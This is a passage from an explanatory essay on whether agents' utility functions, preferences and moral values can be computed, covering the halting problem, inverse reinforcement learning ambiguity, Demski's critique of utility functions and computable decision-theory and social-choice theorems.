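This argument drew two main replies. One set it out in steps: some utility functions can be found this way, the universe is computable, and therefore all utility functions are computable, which does not follow. The other reply was that something can be determined empirically without being computable. If the fine-structure constant encoded the answers to the halting problem, for example, measurement could reveal them, but no algorithm could compute them.

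The first reply adds the premise that the universe is computable, which the commenter had not stated. The second describes a universe where that premise is false. The commenter's argument is better than either reply suggests, but it needs several premises.

### The missing premises

A fuller version of the argument for a particular agent goes like this:

1. There is one finite set of instructions for finding out which of any two outcomes on an infinite list the agent prefers. The instructions always lead to the right answer, and the observer knows when to stop.
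2. One program can calculate what would happen if an observer followed these instructions with this agent.
3. The program can therefore simulate the observer for any two outcomes, wait for the simulated observer to stop, and print the answer.

This is the earlier simulation argument, with an agent in place of the technician's apparatus, and it is valid. The program can also turn the comparisons into a utility function by taking the outcomes one at a time and assigning each a number that reflects its rank among those before it. If coffee gets 0 and the agent prefers tea, tea gets 1. Juice, which the agent ranks between them, gets ½, and water, which ranks last, gets −1.

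The second premise requires both computable laws and a finite description of the agent. Geroch and Hartle excluded prepared objects from their experiments, and a person is a prepared object. If an agent could read K from the exact position of a particle in its own brain, no finite description of the agent would be enough to predict all its choices, even under computable laws.

The first premise is also easy to underestimate. Suppose all the laws are computable, and for each n an agent has to choose between two boxes marked 0 and 1, switching as often as she likes. She takes box 0, runs the nth program on a computer with unlimited memory, and switches to box 1 if the program halts. Her final choices solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can compute them except in the limit. An observer may never know that her choice of box 0 is final.

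For each n, some fixed waiting time is long enough, but no program can calculate such a time for every n. An observer's ability to find each of the agent's preferences doesn't make the preferences computable, because computability requires a single method that works for all of them.

The argument also requires an agent who can face infinitely many choices, each from the same starting point. A real person would learn from earlier choices and get bored, so they would not face each choice from the same starting point. They would also die after making finitely many choices, all of which a lookup table could hold.

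Given these premises, the argument shows that preferences are computable if an observer can find them this way. It does not cover utility functions that nobody has or that an agent's choices do not reveal, so the fact that some utility functions are computable still does not show that all are.

### An agent who consults the constant

Suppose that the fine-structure constant equals K. For each n, an agent receives tray n, which holds an apple and a pear. She measures the constant accurately enough to work out its nth digit, then takes the apple if the digit is 1 and the pear if it is 0. With the earlier reading of 0.3712, she takes an apple, a pear, an apple, a pear and a pear from the first five trays.

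An observer can find out her choice from any tray by showing it to her and waiting, because she always chooses eventually. The first premise is therefore true. But a program that predicted all her choices could also determine which programs halt. No program can do that, so no program can predict all her choices, and the second premise is false.

The agent herself only follows a short program with access to a measuring instrument, and her choices are computable relative to K. If the constant were computable, the same rule would produce computable choices.

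Whether a utility function is computable depends partly on how we describe the outcomes. One could argue that her preferences are computable because she just wants her fruit to match the digit. A program can easily calculate her utility if the description of each outcome includes both the digit and the fruit, but no program can if it includes only the tray number and the fruit. Under either description, her choices from the numbered trays are uncomputable, and those choices are what the observer sees.

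### Rock piles

Another comment in the thread distinguished implicit utility functions, which an observer can find from behaviour, from explicit ones, which an agent claims to have. An agent might say it wants to put rocks into piles whose sizes correspond to programs that never halt. But it will actually build piles for programs it thinks never halt, either because it has a proof or because they pass some rule of thumb.

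Given the five programs from the earlier example, an agent that relies on proofs would build a pile of two rocks, since program 2 obviously counts forever, and a pile of four, since mathematicians have proved that no positive cube is the sum of two others. It would not build a pile of five, because nobody knows whether there is an odd perfect number. An agent that assumes any program still running after a million steps will run forever would build a pile of five, but it would also build one for a program that counts to a billion and stops.

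The two agents say they have the same aim, and no program can determine for every n whether a pile of n rocks fits it. But if the laws are computable and each agent has a finite description, a program can predict what either agent will have built by any given date.

The second agent's later behaviour can give some evidence for its professed aim. Suppose it sees the program stop at a billion steps and takes the pile apart. An agent that merely liked piles for programs that run past a million steps would leave the pile standing. But an observer could also describe a computable aim that includes taking the pile apart. To choose between that aim and the professed one, the observer has to decide whether building the pile was a mistake.

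If the constant encoded K, the agent could read the digits and build exactly the right piles. Its behaviour would then match its professed aim and be uncomputable.

### Goals and rationality

The commenter's method can work for a perfectly rational agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can in principle identify an optimal agent's goal by designing environments and watching the agent act in them. Some harmless ambiguity remains, because doubling every utility changes no choices.

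People make mistakes, however. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer from behaviour about the goals of someone who may be irrational in unknown ways. They assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further experiments would add nothing.

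A pair (p, R) represents the person. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair is compatible with the person if p(R) is the policy they follow.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. Complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no goals. It does not even determine whether the goals are computable, since entirely predictable behaviour is compatible with wanting rock piles for exactly the programs that never halt.

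For example, suppose someone chooses between tea, coffee and water each morning, and has coffee on Mondays and tea on every other day. At least four pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the best drink, but the second best on Mondays | Tea 1, coffee 0, water −1 |
| Takes the worst drink, but the second worst on Mondays | Tea −1, coffee 0, water 1 |
| Always takes the best drink | 1 for coffee on Mondays and tea on other days, otherwise 0 |
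| Takes coffee on Mondays and tea on other days, whatever the rewards | Always 0 |

The first two rows have opposite goals but identical behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if the pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, (−p, −R) is too.

A helper would need to know which row is right. If the first is, the coffee is a lapse and the helper should bring tea every day. If the second is, the helper should bring water. If the third is, the person's choices are already perfect, and if the fourth is, it makes no difference what the helper brings.

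A cautious helper cannot avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If the only choices are tea and coffee, the helper could limit its expected loss to half the worst possible by tossing a coin, but no strategy guarantees less.

### Does simplicity help?

The second and fourth rows look perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject them as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

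1. Applying p to R gives the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into the third and fourth rows: "reward whatever the policy does" and "follow the policy regardless". These pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing both parts of a pair takes two minus signs, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

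They also argue that any pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the third and fourth rows, because it has to specify how irrational each choice is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every such bias. Judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures, and people change their minds about what is irrational.

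This last part is a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee wrote that the submitted version needed more rigorous support for its key assumption about complexity, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. The same referee thought the result without simplicity added little to earlier work. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

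A reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest one. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might combine a person's real goals with their real biases. The fourth row would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. Under Solomonoff's weights, even ten extra bits would make that row about a thousand times less likely, so "nearly as simple" may not be enough to support Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion.

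Opposite goals are a harder problem. "Take the best" and "take the worst" are equally short instructions, and which of R and −R is shorter to write may depend on whether the programming language records gains or costs. It would be strange for that convention to determine what a person wants.

### Objections and replies

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second one. The switch might have overridden the agent's preference for the first button, or freed it to act on a preference for the second. The agent might also be rational throughout, with the switch changing what it prefers. One reader objected that the question of what it prefers doesn't apply to such an agent, any more than it applies to a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that many human values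 behave like this agent, because considerations of doubtful relevance sway them.

Another reader proposed that we watch people learn. Suppose a baby is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. At first the baby eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth repetition the baby reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. We could infer that the baby prefers the cupcake if we make the weak assumption that people drift towards what they like. This seems sensible, but it is still an assumption about the planner, and the reversed planner, which drifts towards what it dislikes, would eat the same cupcakes.

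Physics also has rival theories that no data can distinguish. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever change the odds between the two theories, but this doesn't matter in practice because they make the same predictions. It does matter for preferences, because people who act on different accounts of someone's goals will do different things. A commenter gave the example of a coffee drinker whose behaviour can be predicted equally well by two accounts. On one, they would rather drink less coffee but have failed to cut down. On the other, they want heroin, because they would enjoy it if they tried it, and their mistake is not having tried it.

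The most fundamental objection came from a reader called Veedrac, and Armstrong answers it in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac thought it was simply a fact that he preferred a happy life to one of pure agony. He argued that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary in the same way as those on a temperature scale, where some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation we place on an agent. He said that people agree about each other's preferences because they evolved similar machinery for empathy, and that an outside observer without it would not attribute any specific preferences to them. Veedrac asked whether this would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience.

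Armstrong claims more in his reply than the theorem establishes. The theorem is about policies, which don't include what happens inside a person. Veedrac's evidence that he dislikes agony is the experience itself, not his record of avoiding it. If such experiences are facts, preferences could be facts too, even though behaviour doesn't determine them.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has three kings and two tens. Only one possible hand would beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, because she has counted the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think she will probably lose, because he seems so confident. Watching her in other situations might not reveal which explanation is right without assumptions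 about her rationality, but examining her decision procedure could show which estimate she used. An observer would still need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about searching for goals inside AI systems, since such searches assume that one can list and specify the possible goals in advance.

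### What later work assumes

Researchers have since distinguished ambiguity that experiments can remove from the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Suppose an observer has only a record of past behaviour, and two possible worlds would produce the same record even though a different action is best for the person in each. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any method for picking the best action from the record is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds. Because the record is the same, the method has the same probability of picking each action in both worlds, and the two actions' probabilities can't both exceed one half. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, but an experiment or a reliable statement from the person could.

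Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which the observer even knows the goal. A medical AI system chooses between two treatments, which succeed in 40% and 60% of cases. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at a certain level. Different models of the disease fit all the data. One implies success rates of 20% and 80% for these patients, so the system would choose the second treatment. Another implies 80% and 40%, so the system would choose the first. The observer cannot tell which model the system uses. The LessWrong commenter's observer, who can put the agent in any universe, could find out the system's choice by testing it on such patients.

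No such test removes Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because their observer already knows the results. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) quantifies what remains hidden. If a hundred possible goals lead to only two kinds of observable behaviour, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit about its goal. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals would take between six and seven bits.

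To get further, researchers have to assume something about the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard assumption in economics, that people choose better options more often according to a fixed formula. Let Q(a) be the value that a person places on option a, including its later consequences. The formula implies that

log(probability of a / probability of b) = Q(a) − Q(b).

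In a logit choice model, if someone takes tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time, tea is worth about one unit more to them. The choices determine only this difference, so the values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. Even with this model, choices don't uniquely determine a person's rewards, their beliefs and how much they care about the future together, so economists have to assume some of these. For example, they may assume that a player wants to win the game, and then infer the player's beliefs.

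*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a way to learn about the planner from tasks with known goals. It cites one study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they wanted to avoid obstacles. Such estimates help with other tasks only if people plan similarly in them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the preferences and decision errors of language models together, but it assumes a particular planning procedure and starts with prior probabilities for both. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests its method on agents whose true beliefs and desires are available for comparison, and does not claim that behaviour alone would identify them. The theoretical study *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity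 several common assumptions leave, and concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate it except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they encode views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

A normative assumption could repair the LessWrong commenter's argument. Suppose a rule assigns preferences to people based on their behaviour, and a program can apply the rule to any two outcomes after finitely many observations. If a program can also predict a person's behaviour, the preferences the rule assigns to that person are computable. But this depends on the rule as well as the person. A rule that accepted people's own statements about their preferences would assign the rock-pile builder preferences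 that no program can compute.

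## Can a rational agent have preferences that no algorithm computes?

The rock-pile builder has an unusual aim, but much simpler preferences can also be uncomputable. Suppose an agent wants only for someone to press a certain button at some time. A history of the world has utility 1 if someone presses the button, however late, and utility 0 if nobody ever does.

We can write a history as an endless string with one digit for each day, 1 if someone presses the button that day and 0 if not. A program that reads 0001 can print 1 and stop. If it reads only 0s, it must eventually stop and print an answer that is accurate to within, say, a quarter. If it stops after 1,000 zeros, it prints the same answer for a history in which the first press comes on day 1,001. The answer should be close to 0 if the button is never pressed and close to 1 if it is first pressed on day 1,001, so the program is wrong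 about at least one of these histories.

In the button example, two histories can agree for as many days as one likes and still differ in utility by 1, whereas finitely many digits of a history are always enough to determine a computable utility to within a given error. A halting oracle would not help, because a program that consults one still reads only finitely many days before it stops. Such an oracle does make the halting number K computable. A participant in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* remarked that utility functions might not be "remotely" computable if no finite string can describe a world, and the button is an example.

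If a program generates the world, the program's text is a finite description of that world, but an algorithm that computed the utility of every such world would solve the halting problem. For any program p, we can write a program for a world in which a machine presses the button on day n if p halts at step n, and never presses it otherwise. The utility of this world is 1 if p halts and 0 if it runs forever. In this version, a halting oracle would be enough to compute the utility.

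### Reductive utility

In Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. The example comes from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. On any day the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it always waits, it gets the worst result. Demski uses the example against a view he calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

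- A rational agent's beliefs are about complete worlds, each of which is roughly a full physical configuration of the universe.
- The agent's preferences correspond to a utility function that gives each world a number.
- A program can calculate this number from a description of the world to within any allowed error.

Demski had not seen anyone defend the whole view in writing and acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man. But he thought many people assume much of it. An agent seemingly has to calculate utilities to act on them, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a computable brain to have uncomputable preferences.

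Some readers replied that people often pursue goals they cannot evaluate. A general can tell that an action makes victory more likely without being able to calculate the probability. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can pick it up without working out what they will spend it on. Demski answered that Go programs such as AlphaGo also rely on rough estimates, but they learn those estimates from feedback. That requires evaluating a result at some point, which is possible in Go because games end. If nobody has pressed the button yet, there is no final result to learn from.

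The third part of reductive utility also excludes the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives a utility of 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. After any number of tails, the payoff could still be arbitrarily large, so no finite utility for an endless run of tails fits with the utilities of the other outcomes. Both examples lead to paradoxes, so a supporter of reductive utility might be glad to exclude them, but wanting someone to press a button does not seem irrational.

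One reader thought that Demski had chosen a bad description of the world. If there are only two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", the utility is trivial to compute. Demski answered that the agent observes what happens each day, and a model with two worlds cannot represent those observations. In another reply he considered adding a digit at the front of the string to indicate whether anyone ever presses the button. The string 1000... would then describe no possible history, because the first digit indicates a press and the remaining digits record none. He challenged the reader to find a description that makes the utility computable, covers every world and has no invalid strings.

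This is impossible if a program must also be able to read each day's events from the description. Given any string with utility 1, a program could search through the days until it found a press. The search would always succeed, so by the compactness argument used earlier for K, some fixed number of digits would be enough for all these strings. The first press would then have to come by some fixed day, but it can come on any day.

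### Valuing events instead of worlds

Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, which are things it can think about, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "someone will press the button". Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The framework does not need worlds, which would be events that settle every question. Its axioms assume that one can always describe an event in more detail.

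The values have to be consistent when the agent divides an event E into cases. If P is probability and V is value, then for any event A

V(E) = [P(E and A) × V(E and A) + P(E and not A) × V(E and not A)] / P(E).

Expected utilities satisfy this formula too, but on the reductive view one starts with the utility of each world and averages these utilities to get the value of an event. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the values of events come first, and the agent never has to evaluate a complete world. Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about events than that they have utility functions.

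He uses the button to show how this affects computability. Suppose the agent thinks the first press will come on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/8, on day 3 with probability 1/16 and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that nobody ever presses it. If a press is worth 1, the agent's expected utility starts at 1/2. After n days without a press, it is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ),

which is 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/1025 after ten. These values satisfy the consistency formula. On the first day, for example, a press has probability 1/4 and value 1, while no press has probability 3/4 and value 1/3, and the average is 1/2.

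No program can calculate the utility of a complete history, but a program can calculate all these expectations because the agent assigns almost no probability to a very late first press. Similarly, programs that halt very late contribute almost nothing to the computable number M. If the agent could press the button itself, it would do so at once, since "I press it today" has a value of 1. Demski does not claim to solve the procrastination paradox, which is about an agent that tries to work out from its own program whether it will ever act.

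Any ordinary combination of probabilities and utilities fits the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Demski had heard that the reverse conversion is also possible, but only by a method that does not construct the utility function. He therefore suspected, but had not proved, that more agents have computable values for events than have computable utilities for worlds.

### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, whose argument about testing hypercomputers appeared earlier, doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She thought researchers should first understand the computable case, since even that is far from settled. She also found discontinuous utilities strange because an agent with one may have no best option. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵗ and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting one more day to press is always better, but never pressing is the worst choice.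 If the utility were a continuous function of the string of days, some history would be at least as good as every other.

Demski replied that he wanted to allow every preference that does not let others exploit the agent, to avoid excluding preferences that people actually have. When there is no best option, he would look for a bound on how much the agent loses. In this example, an agent that presses the button on day 10 falls short of the upper limit by less than a thousandth. He admitted that there is no foolproof test for whether an agent will procrastinate forever. The most one can do is rely on judgement, such as that of a person who watches the agent wait and tells it to press the button now.

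In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy also argued that computable expectations are harder to get than Demski's example suggests. Suppose that coin tosses choose a random program, as in the definition of Chaitin's Omega, and that a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts at step n. An algorithm can calculate the probability of any finite history, because the random program can read at most n coin tosses in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is Omega, so the expected utility is also Omega, which no algorithm can compute.

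Demski's exchange with another reader suggests a way out. Standard probability theory requires the probability of "the machine presses the button at some time" to equal the infinite sum of the probabilities that the first press comes on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework does not require this, because an agent could never enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs. The agent can therefore give the event any probability q between Omega and 1. If s is the probability of a press in the first n days, then after n days without one, the agent expects a later press with probability

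(q − s) / (1 − s).

A program can calculate this if q is computable.

The drawback is that the agent's confidence in a later press never approaches 0, however long it waits. Since Omega is uncomputable, a computable q has to be greater than Omega. As days pass without a press, s approaches Omega, and the agent's confidence approaches (q − Ω)/(1 − Ω). If Omega were 0.72 and q were 0.86, the agent would always think a later press at least as likely as not, even after a trillion days without one.

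Demski accepts such a consequence in his preferred version of the theory, which relies on logical induction, a method of revising probabilities so that no sufficiently simple betting strategy can exploit them. An agent that uses this method and gains by waiting might wait forever while still believing that it will stop. Demski regards this belief as coherent, just as it is consistent to believe in non-standard numbers, but he adds that we might strongly object if a system we built behaved this way.

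Demski and Kosoy agreed that an agent should not need to know microscopic physics to have preferences. Kosoy thought that utility could be a function of whatever high-level description the agent uses, with physics filling in the details. If so, one can reject the first part of reductive utility without giving up utility functions. Demski later called his contrast between the two views a false dichotomy, and conceded to a commenter that he had argued only for a possibly more useful alternative to one particular view. One could, for example, keep a utility function over worlds and require only that the agent's expectations be computable.

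### Rice's theorem

In another discussion of Demski's essay, commenters considered an agent outside a universe who chooses which program the universe will run. One thought the agent could have a computable utility function over outcomes, including "never halts", even though no algorithm can always determine which outcome a given program leads to. Another replied that the agent's utilities for the programs themselves could not be computable, by a slight generalisation of Rice's theorem.

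Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how someone has written it. "Prints 7 and stops" is such a property, while "is less than a page long" is not. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can determine in every case which ones have it. The commenter's version replaces the property with a number. If a program can calculate a utility for every program, and programs that compute the same thing always get the same utility, then all programs get the same utility. The proof is short:

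1. Let a be the utility of a program that runs forever and prints nothing. Suppose some program G has a different utility, b.
2. For any program p, write a program q that first runs p without printing anything and then, if p halts, does whatever G does.
3. If p halts, q computes the same thing as G and has utility b. If p runs forever, q prints nothing and has utility a.
4. Calculating the utility of q to within a third of the difference between a and b would therefore show whether p halts. No program can do this for every p, so there is no such G.

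The theorem does not apply to an agent who cares how long programs take, because q is slower than G. An agent who only wants a program to halt within its first million steps can calculate the utility of every program by running it for a million steps.

The first commenter's distinction also holds. In Go, it is much easier to see who has won a finished game than to find a winning move in an unfinished one. Similarly, an agent may find it easy to say which outcomes it likes, even if no program can calculate how good each of its options is. However, no one can observe an outcome like "never halts" or "nobody ever presses the button", and the second commenter doubted that "never halts" should count as an outcome at all.

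### Gambles

Decision theorists usually define rationality by how preferences fit together, not by what the agent can calculate. The best-known definition is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and applies to preferences between gambles, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, starts from their axioms, which are roughly as follows:

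- The agent can compare any two gambles, and if it likes Q at least as much as P and R at least as much as Q, it likes R at least as much as P.
- If someone mixes P and Q with the same third gamble in the same proportions, the agent's preference between them stays the same.
- If the agent ranks Q strictly between P and R, then some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and another is better.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and we set tea at 1 and water at 0. If they are indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water, coffee has a utility of 0.6.

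An agent who ranks gambles by the probability that someone ever presses the button satisfies all three axioms, so by the usual standard, a rational agent can have a utility function that no algorithm computes.

Whether this is a problem for a computable agent depends partly on what utilities are. Lopez-Wild distinguishes two views. On the behaviourist view, a utility function is only a way for an outsider to represent an agent's preferences, and the agent need not calculate it or even have the concept of utility. On the mentalist view, utilities are psychologically real and may guide what the agent does. The argument that an agent must be able to calculate its utilities to use them makes sense only on the mentalist view.

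But an outsider who wants to predict an agent's choices also needs to calculate the utility function. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the classical theorem guarantees that this function exists but gives no general method for finding it. The standard proof measures the utility of coffee by the exact probability at which the person is indifferent between coffee and a gamble on tea. It doesn't show how to find that probability, and a finite amount of information may never be enough to establish exact indifference.

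Lopez-Wild's proof uses only strict preferences. As with the technician's two test masses, a program can check at the same time whether the person prefers coffee to a one-third chance of tea and whether they prefer a two-thirds chance of tea to coffee. One check eventually succeeds, which narrows the possible range of coffee's utility. Repeating this on the remaining range gives the utility to within any allowed error.

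The theorem requires the agent to have preferences between all gambles over a suitable space of outcomes, such as the real numbers. These preferences must satisfy the second and third axioms and a computable version of the first, which adds two conditions. Small enough changes to a gamble must never reverse a strict preference. And for any simple gamble (one with finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and fractions as probabilities), a program must be able to enumerate everything the agent ranks strictly above it and everything the agent ranks strictly below it. The resulting utility function is computable and unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which must also be computable.

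Lopez-Wild assumes that preferences are computable and derives that the utility function is computable too. The proof also shows that a program can calculate the utility function if it can consult the preferences as an oracle. An observer with access to someone's choices can therefore work out their utilities, but it does not follow that a program could do so without that access.

The preference about the button fails the requirement that small changes never reverse a strict preference. "Nobody ever presses it" is worse than a fair coin toss between a press today and no press ever. But histories in which the first press comes later and later get arbitrarily close to "nobody ever presses it", and each of them is better than the coin toss. The theorem assumes the requirement, so it excludes Demski's example and gives no reason to think the preference irrational.

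Lopez-Wild also proves part of the converse. A computable utility function yields preferences of the required kind if the space of outcomes is computably compact, which means that whenever infinitely many describable regions cover the space, a program can find finitely many of them that also cover it. It is an open question whether the result holds without this condition, and whether there is a computable version of Leonard Savage's theorem, which would derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices.

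### Shopping

In earlier work on choices without gambles, *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong (1996) study consumers who choose quantities of goods. They assume that people can calculate only what a Turing machine can, so all prices, quantities and preferences in their theory are computable. A preference is computable in their sense if a program can confirm that a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another whenever this is true. The program may run forever if the consumer is indifferent, and in general no program can recognise indifference.

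On this assumption, Richter and Wong prove that a preference is computable if and only if a computable utility function represents it. The consumer may still be unable to calculate what to buy, because for some computable utility functions, no best affordable bundle has computable quantities. They rule this out with a condition common in economics, that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. There is then always a computable best bundle. If each combination of prices and income also has only one best bundle, a single program can calculate it in every case.

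Richter and Wong also ask when a computable utility function can explain observed purchases. Suppose someone with £8 buys two apples and three pears when apples cost £1 and pears £2. When the prices are swapped, they buy three apples and two pears. Each time, they could have bought the other bundle for £7, so no utility function that favours larger quantities can explain both choices. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such reversals, including those that occur over a longer chain of purchases. Richter and Wong prove that, for finitely many observations in which the consumer spends all their money, a computable utility function explains the purchases if and only if they satisfy the axiom.

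With infinitely many observations, this is no longer true. Richter and Wong take an example from earlier work by Leonid Hurwicz and Richter, in which a program can calculate what the consumer buys at any prices and income, and the purchases satisfy the Strong Axiom. Let x be the bundle with one unit of the first good and none of the second. The purchases imply that the consumer prefers x to another bundle y, and prefers y to every bundle in a sequence that approaches x. Any utility function that explains these preferences must be discontinuous, so it is not computable.

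This case goes further than the button because the consumer's choices are computable, but no computable utility function explains them. An observer who could predict everything the consumer will buy therefore could not conclude that the consumer has a computable utility function. One could reject such preferences because they are discontinuous, but continuity would be an additional condition on rationality that the consistency of the consumer's choices does not imply.

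### Societies

Economists have also asked whether a rule for combining many people's preferences can be computable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more alternatives satisfies the following three conditions when the number of people is finite:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
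- Nondictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences always become society's.

In a finite society with finitely many alternatives, a lookup table can compute any rule. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that infinite societies have rules that satisfy Unanimity and Independence and have no dictator. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, proved that no such rule is computable when the people are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A rule is computable here if, for each pair of alternatives x and y, a single program can determine whether society prefers x to y. Its input consists of programs that can tell, for any person, whether that person prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent.

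If society has no dictator, a program that calculated its preference would solve the halting problem. Call a group decisive if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does. Under Unanimity and Independence, a finite decisive group can be divided repeatedly to find a smaller decisive group, until only one person is left, who is a dictator. So without a dictator, no finite group is decisive, and any group containing all but finitely many people is. Take any program p, and let person i prefer x to y if p halts within i steps, and y to x otherwise. If p halts, all but finitely many people prefer x, so society does too. If p runs forever, everyone prefers y, so society does too.

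Mihara requires the rule to be computable. For each pair of alternatives x and y, a program must be able to identify who prefers x to y, but an individual's preferences over all the alternatives, of which there may be uncountably many, need not be computable. He defends requiring a computable rule as a version of due process, because such a rule gives the same result whoever applies it and leaves no room for personal judgement.

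A society can be infinite even if it has only a few people. Mihara imagines an agency that consults a few experts about how to regulate a new medicine. The experts' preferences depend on facts that nobody will know in time, such as how many people would die under a permissive policy. Each pair of an expert and a possibility counts as an "individual", so the society is infinite if there are infinitely many possibilities. A computable rule that satisfies Unanimity and Independence then has to follow one expert's preferences for one possibility, even if a different possibility turns out to be true. Mihara's dissertation discusses avoiding this result by letting the program that carries out the rule consult an oracle.

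## Are moral values computable if they can be found out?

Even a rule that combined everyone's preferences might not determine what is morally right, since a whole society can prefer something wrong. The LessWrong commenter's method of finding a utility function by putting an agent into various universes has the same limitation. As another participant in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* pointed out, the utility function in a moral theory such as utilitarianism need not belong to any agent. The method would find it only if we had a morally perfect agent to experiment on.

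We would also have to recognise that agent. If we did so by comparing its choices with what is right, we would already need to know what is right. Some philosophers avoid this problem by describing a suitable judge in nonmoral terms and defining value by how that judge would respond.

### Defining value by a judge

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, his observer knows all nonmoral facts, perceives everything, has no personal interests or passions that affect the verdict, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. If the observer also had to know the moral facts, the definition would be circular. According to Wikipedia's *Ideal observer theory*, supporters need not believe that such an observer exists.

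In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis defined a value roughly as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He noted that this raises further questions, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

Both theories describe a trial that determines whether something is valuable, in which we put the question to the judge under the right conditions and record the response. If the judge is a person with a finite description, the laws of nature are computable, and the trial always ends, the earlier simulation argument applies. For example, suppose the right conditions are a quiet week spent imagining the thing, with a fixed encyclopedia to consult. A program could simulate the week and print the verdict, so value would be computable.

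Firth's observer is different. For each n, consider a case in which Ann has promised Ben to press a button today if the nth program on a list halts, and not to press it otherwise, and nothing else is at stake. The observer knows whether the program halts, because that is a nonmoral fact, and presumably approves of Ann keeping her promise. Pressing the button is therefore right exactly when the nth program halts, and no algorithm can determine this for every n. Nobody can run this trial either, because there is no way to build the observer from raw materials.

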